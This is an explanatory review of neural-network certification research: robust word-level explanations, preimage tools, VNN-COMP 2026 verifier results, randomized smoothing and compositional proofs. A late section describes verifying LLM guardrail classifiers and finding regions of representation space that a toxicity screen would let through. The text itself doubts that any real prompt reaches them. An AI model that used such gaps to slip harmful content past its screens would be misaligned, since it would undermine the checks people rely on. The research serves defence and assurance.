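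La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, applied this idea to text. They call an explanation optimal if it has the lowest total cost, which means the fewest words if every word costs the same. They mostly let each word outside the explanation vary within the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its k nearest words. They could also let every number in the embedding vary by up to a fixed amount. When that amount was 0.1, the explanation for a review calling a film "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" already needed every word.

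One of their two algorithms finds the shortest explanation by learning from counterexamples:

1. Propose a set of words to keep fixed, starting with none.
2. Ask a verifier whether the answer can change while those words stay fixed.
3. If it can, record which words the counterexample altered. Any robust explanation must contain at least one of them.
4. Propose the smallest set that includes a word from every recorded counterexample, and check again.

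If one counterexample changes words 2 and 5 and another changes words 5 and 8, the next proposal is word 5 alone, because both change it. When a proposal passes verification, no shorter explanation can exist, because a shorter set would miss at least one counterexample. However, a single explanation needs many verification runs. La Malfa and colleagues sped up the search by generating attacks that change only a few words, since these narrow the choice fastest.

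The experiments used 40 texts for each of three tasks, drawn from short film reviews, Twitter and longer IMDB reviews. The networks had at most 20,000 parameters, and each word's embedding had only five numbers. One network labelled the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, although it is mild praise. The explanation showed that the network had treated "not" as a sign of a negative review and failed to combine it with "dreadful". This seems to me the best argument for the method, since a developer can act on such a finding.

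The researchers also searched for explanations that exclude certain words, such as people's names. If no robust explanation exists without the names, then changing only the names can change the decision. They found this for reviews mentioning Austin Powers and Salma Hayek. For the Hayek review, however, the box covered the 375 nearest words, and a box that large makes it easier to find a replacement that changes the decision.

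La Malfa and colleagues then checked whether explanations from Anchors were robust in this sense:

| Network type | Texts | Average precision of Anchors | Share proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The two columns measure different things. Anchors samples plausible replacement words from a language model, while the verifier covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no word. An anchor can therefore fail the robustness check because of an input that nobody could type. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was never designed to give a worst-case guarantee. The figures do show that anchors can average above 99% precision without having one.

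The algorithm can repair an explanation from Anchors by keeping the words that Anchors chose and adding the fewest words needed to make the whole explanation robust. La Malfa and colleagues did this for three film reviews, including the "dreadful" one, which a convolutional network had classified correctly. The repaired explanations are still fairly short and are now provably robust.

### Measuring how much of a region is safe

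After the survey, Kwiatkowska's group developed its preimage method into two tools, PREMAP and PREMAP2. Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on a network that assigns each point on a square to one of four parking lots. For the first lot, the exact method took about 3,111 seconds and PREMAP took about 1.1. PREMAP covered about 96% of the true preimage with four polytopes, while the exact answer needed ten. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, PREMAP cut the average time from 6,363 seconds to about 11, with 91% coverage.

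The parking network has two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, so these times are better evidence of how much longer exact computation takes than of how the methods would perform on realistic systems. Images of handwritten digits were harder. When Zhang and colleagues let a 3 × 3 patch in the centre of an image take any values, PREMAP covered the whole preimage in 2.6 seconds. With a 4 × 4 patch, it covered only 43% after more than eight minutes.

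Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, built PREMAP2 for such cases. It improves the choice of which neuron to split on and avoids heavy computation where possible. The researchers placed patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels at random on traffic signs and gave each tool ten minutes to cover 90% of the harmless patterns. On the harder cases, the share completed in time rose from 32% to 79% for a fully connected network and from 30% to 68% for a convolutional one.

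When a run finishes, the tool has mapped most of the harmless patterns. The sign may still be unsafe, because an attacker would choose from the patterns it hasn't mapped. The polytopes come with a proof, but the tool estimates their volume from random samples, so Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals.

They also tried PREMAP2 on outlier detection, using a network that classifies points on a plane into two familiar groups or as outliers. Computing an over-approximation of the familiar region took 2.9 seconds, and every point outside it is guaranteed to be labeled an outlier. An under-approximation took 6.9 seconds and guarantees that no point inside it will be labeled an outlier. Earlier work with over-approximations had certified only the outliers.

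To explain a network's answers, Björklund and colleagues moved a 4 × 4 patch across an image and used PREMAP2 to estimate what share of all possible patch patterns would change the answer. A larger share marks a more important area. They tested this on 20 images that each combined a traffic sign with three unrelated pictures, a design from Anani and colleagues' 2025 work on certified explanations. The areas PREMAP2 picked out always lay on the sign, but in about a fifth of cases no patch changed the answer, so there was nothing to rank. When the researchers also used PREMAP2's running time as an indicator of importance, the results came close to those of SHAP, the best of the three standard explanation methods they tried.

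The standard methods took a couple of seconds at most, whereas PREMAP2 could take ten minutes per patch. The importance ranking also uses the estimated share of harmful patterns, not the part the tool has proved, so it offers a weaker guarantee than a robust explanation. However, it works on images and measures sensitivity more finely.

The fairness experiment compared groups instead of pairs of individuals. Björklund and colleagues measured how often small networks predicted a high income for men and for women, and allowed a difference of 0.15. For a network with five inputs and 15 hidden neurons, PREMAP2 put the rate for women between 0.511 and 0.532 and the rate for men between 0.669 and 0.685, averaged over several runs. They conclude that this network always violates the threshold. If the threshold is a plain difference, as their discussion of a smaller network suggests, these averages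 don't support that conclusion, because the gap could be anywhere from 0.137 to 0.174.

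## Seven challenges for certification and the evidence on each

Kwiatkowska and Zhang end their survey with seven challenges that kept ordinary developers from using certification tools in 2023. Much of the evidence since then comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in July 2026.

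### Changes that keep the meaning

Most certificates limit how far each pixel may change, but a car's camera must handle moving objects and fading light. Kwiatkowska and Zhang wanted specifications that describe such changes directly.

One approach puts a generative network in front of the classifier. In VNN-COMP's distribution-shift benchmark, the generator slants a handwritten digit by an amount that depends on a few numbers, and the classifier labels the result. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks every image the generator can produce for a range of those numbers. The certificate covers a realistic kind of change, but how well it does so depends on how accurately the generator imitates that change.

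The MetaRoom benchmark concerns camera movement. Its designers work out the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves, and the verifier checks every image within those limits, including many that no camera could take. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and a camera on a real robot would shake more.

Until 2026, the competition's language for writing properties couldn't express a comparison between two runs of the same network, which individual fairness requires. The new version can, and every benchmark in the main track now uses it.

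### Robustness without labels

The definition of local robustness uses the correct label, which a person usually has to supply. Kwiatkowska and Zhang suggest judging the network's internal representations instead. Requiring similar inputs to get similar representations is not enough, because a network that gives every input the same representation would meet that requirement.

Asking the network to reconstruct its input closes that loophole. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, test this on autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce what they receive:

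for every x′ within ε of x, ‖N(x′) − x‖∞ ≤ β

The formula contains no labels. Their method proved 44 of 60 such properties on three networks with 10,000 to 39,000 weights. This is a good start on small networks, but accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a classifier using the same representation will be correct.

### Larger networks

In 2023, certification worked only for networks with few inputs, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang thought it would need significant improvements to handle realistic tasks such as object detection. VNN-COMP is the best place to look for those improvements.

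Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 regular track has 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, or about 94%.

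| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It finished second, only 56 problems behind α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. Bak co-wrote the competition report and proposed some of the benchmarks, as did the α,β-CROWN team, so neither tool was tested on entirely unfamiliar problems.

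SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries an attack and then bound propagation, with no case splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Counterexamples often take little computation to find, and tools use most of their sophisticated methods for proofs.

The 94% doesn't estimate how many real networks can be verified, because people choose the benchmarks so that tools have a chance. Participants vote on which ones enter the regular track, and proposers often simplify the networks first:

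- The image transformers (the type of network behind language models) have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. Their designers removed images that an attack could fool, and also those that a simple method could verify.
- The object detector is a version of YOLO with its main part replaced by a much smaller network.
- Nearly a third of the regular problems (1,080) come from one text benchmark whose networks have about 4,000 weights each.

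The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million weights and takes 150,528 input values. Eighteen problems use it, and in the easiest only a single pixel may change. The difficulty of a problem depends at least as much on how many input values may vary as on the size of the network.

Memory is now a major limit. Standard bound-propagation programs keep all their tables on one graphics processor, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from large-scale training to spread the work over several. Better algorithms also help, and *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of cases in branch and bound by as much as 96% in some problems.

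### Speed, precision and wrong answers

Kwiatkowska and Zhang also list the choice between exact, approximate and statistical methods as a challenge. They leave out randomized smoothing, which gives a mathematical guarantee with a small, known chance of error.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its standard form in 2019. The method replaces a network f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds random noise to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and f gives that answer with probability p, greater than one half. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance

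R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The proof doesn't depend on what is inside f, so the method works on large networks. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, at a radius of 0.5. But the guarantee applies to g, so an engineer has to deploy g and run f many times for each decision. Estimating p took 100,000 runs per image, with a 0.1% chance of error. The noise also lowers accuracy. An L2 radius of 0.5 is small, too, since spread evenly over all 150,528 values it changes each by only a third of one brightness level.

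Exact verifiers have a different weakness because their code may contain bugs. The VNN-COMP organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. They mark a claimed proof wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so an unsound proof can go unnoticed.

SobolBox, for example, searches for extreme outputs by sampling and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited it with 204 proofs and marked only two of its answers wrong. Across all tools, the organisers marked 1,135 answers wrong, 955 of them from Agate, an unfinished tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The total includes answers marked wrong for missing counterexamples, so it isn't a count of false proofs.

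It would be better for each verifier to output its proof so that a small, separate program could check it. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues note that verifiers that output proofs have not supported abstraction, which tools rely on to handle realistic networks. They propose a way to combine the two. Ladner and colleagues want to require such proofs eventually.

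A correct proof may not hold for the network as a computer runs it. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each step, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) equals 1. If a network's top two scores are nearly tied, rounding could reverse a decision that the exact formula gets right.

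Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that met the specified conditions only approximately, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software version. If the output misses the specified condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on a borderline case may still change with the software. A certificate for a deployed program therefore also needs a bound on the rounding error, or a margin large enough to absorb it.

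### Proving a system part by part

Most verifiers treat a network as one block. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend assume-guarantee reasoning, which engineers already use for conventional systems. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule: if one part has property P whenever assumption A holds, and the other part guarantees A, then the whole system has P. For example, someone might prove that a car brakes in time if its distance estimates are within two metres of the truth, and then prove that the vision system's estimates are that accurate.

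The hard part is finding a useful A. Take the four-neuron network from earlier and cut it after the first layer. If A gives only a separate range for each neuron, the limit on y₁ is 8, as with intervals before. But z₁ + z₂ is never more than 2 on the input square. With that as the assumption,

y₁ = z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 3(z₁ + z₂) ≤ 6

which is the true maximum.

Duong and colleagues automate the search within a single network. Their program, CoVeNN, cuts the network into pieces and computes a safe range for each neuron at the cut. It then samples the values that occur in practice, guesses narrower ranges, and uses a verifier to confirm or correct them. CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 properties across seven networks, while the two verifiers they compared it with proved 14 and 11 on their own. On the deepest network, which has 110 layers and about a million neurons, CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties, and the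 other two ran out of resources on all 20. Its assumptions are ranges for single neurons, so it can't express a relation between neurons such as z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.

Systems with several components are even harder to certify. A separate competition, described in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), covers networks that steer a physical system in a loop, where each output affects the next input. For agents built on language models, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate checks on the plan, the surroundings and the physical movement, each with a known probability of holding. If each holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are related. At 90% each, the minimum drops to 70%. The paper presents an argument but no experiment, and it lists estimating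 those probabilities from real runs as an open problem.

### Networks that report their uncertainty

An ordinary neural network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, so we can measure how much its answers vary. Certifying it means finding the probability that a network with weights drawn from this distribution satisfies a given property.

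Suppose a model outputs w × x, where its single weight w is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and the output must exceed 0.5 for every x from 0.9 to 1.1. The worst case is x = 0.9, which requires w to be above 0.556. The probability of that is about 98.7%.

For a real network, Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and Kwiatkowska (2020) look for boxes of weights in which bound propagation proves the property, then add up the boxes' probabilities to get a lower limit on the probability that the property holds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang acknowledge that these methods do not scale beyond small networks. If a box contains each of 1,000 independent weights with probability 99%, it contains all of them with a probability of only about 0.004%. Kwiatkowska and Zhang add that standard Bayesian inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, in which case even a correct calculation would start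 from the wrong distribution.

### Learning a robust network

If a network fails certification, the developer may have to retrain it. Certified training tries to avoid this by including worst-case bounds in the training objective. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per test image:

| Images and allowed change per value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
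|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes of small pictures, and 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to eight brightness levels. At that setting, the network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly and has a certificate for 35.49%. More computing time would barely help, since only 1.34% timed out. By contrast, the wide network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be more robust than the standard network despite its lower certified figure.

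Learning theory helps explain why robustness is hard to learn. Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell (2019) studied rules such as "bits 1, 4 and 7 are all on", for inputs of n bits, some of which an opponent may flip. They proved that if the opponent can flip at most a number of bits proportional to log n, an efficient algorithm can learn a robust rule from a reasonable number of examples drawn from a suitable distribution, such as the uniform one. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no algorithm can do so from a number of examples polynomial in n, even under the uniform distribution. Random inputs almost never satisfy a long rule, so a learner can't use them to distinguish it from another long rule, but the opponent can reach inputs on which the two disagree. These theorems concern simple logical rules, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang name the extension to neural networks as future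 work.

### How far proofs reach language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It checks whether one token (a word or piece of a word) keeps the highest score when the numbers representing the input change slightly. GPT-2 scores 50,257 tokens, too many to analyse closely, so the method bounds a few scores in detail and the rest more crudely. Each certificate covers only one next token, but a harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long.

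Better bounds are extending this range. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) verify many cases that earlier methods could not, and the advantage is greater in deeper networks. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, which adapts abstract interpretation to large GPT models.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, studied guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's conversations for harmful content. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last step, where a weighted sum turns the model's internal representation into a score. They drew boxes around the representations of 10,000 toxic texts and asked whether every point inside would be flagged. The lowest weighted sum in a box has an exact formula, so no search is necessary:

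lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here l and u are the limits of the box. Every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through.

Kezins and colleagues call these points "safety holes", which overstates the result. A box around scattered points also contains empty corners. In the toy classifier from earlier, (0.2, 1) and (1, 0.2) are both "red", but the box around them includes (0.2, 0.2), which is "green". The researchers rotated their boxes to fit more tightly, but boxes in hundreds or thousands of dimensions still have many empty corners. They also could not turn any failing point back into text, so perhaps no prompt produces one. When they replaced the boxes with fitted bell curves, they reported probabilistic coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Those figures depend on how well the curves describe toxic text.

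Another approach is to bound the probability of a bad output. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops such bounds for rare events, where earlier methods gave estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. A probability bound seems a more natural target than a proof about every possible prompt, since language models usually generate text partly at random.

### What aviation regulators accept

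Aviation has gone further than most industries in working out where proofs can be used. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, known as ForMuLA. Collins also gave VNN-COMP a benchmark of networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The benchmark's properties are closer to an engineer's concerns than most: small sensor errors must not change the estimate much, the estimate must move in the right direction as readings shift, and certain readings must give an estimate within an expected range.

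EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is stable and robust. Applicants also need evidence about the requirements, the data and the training process. They must verify the model again after converting it into the software that will run on the aircraft, because the rounding problem would arise at that stage. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.
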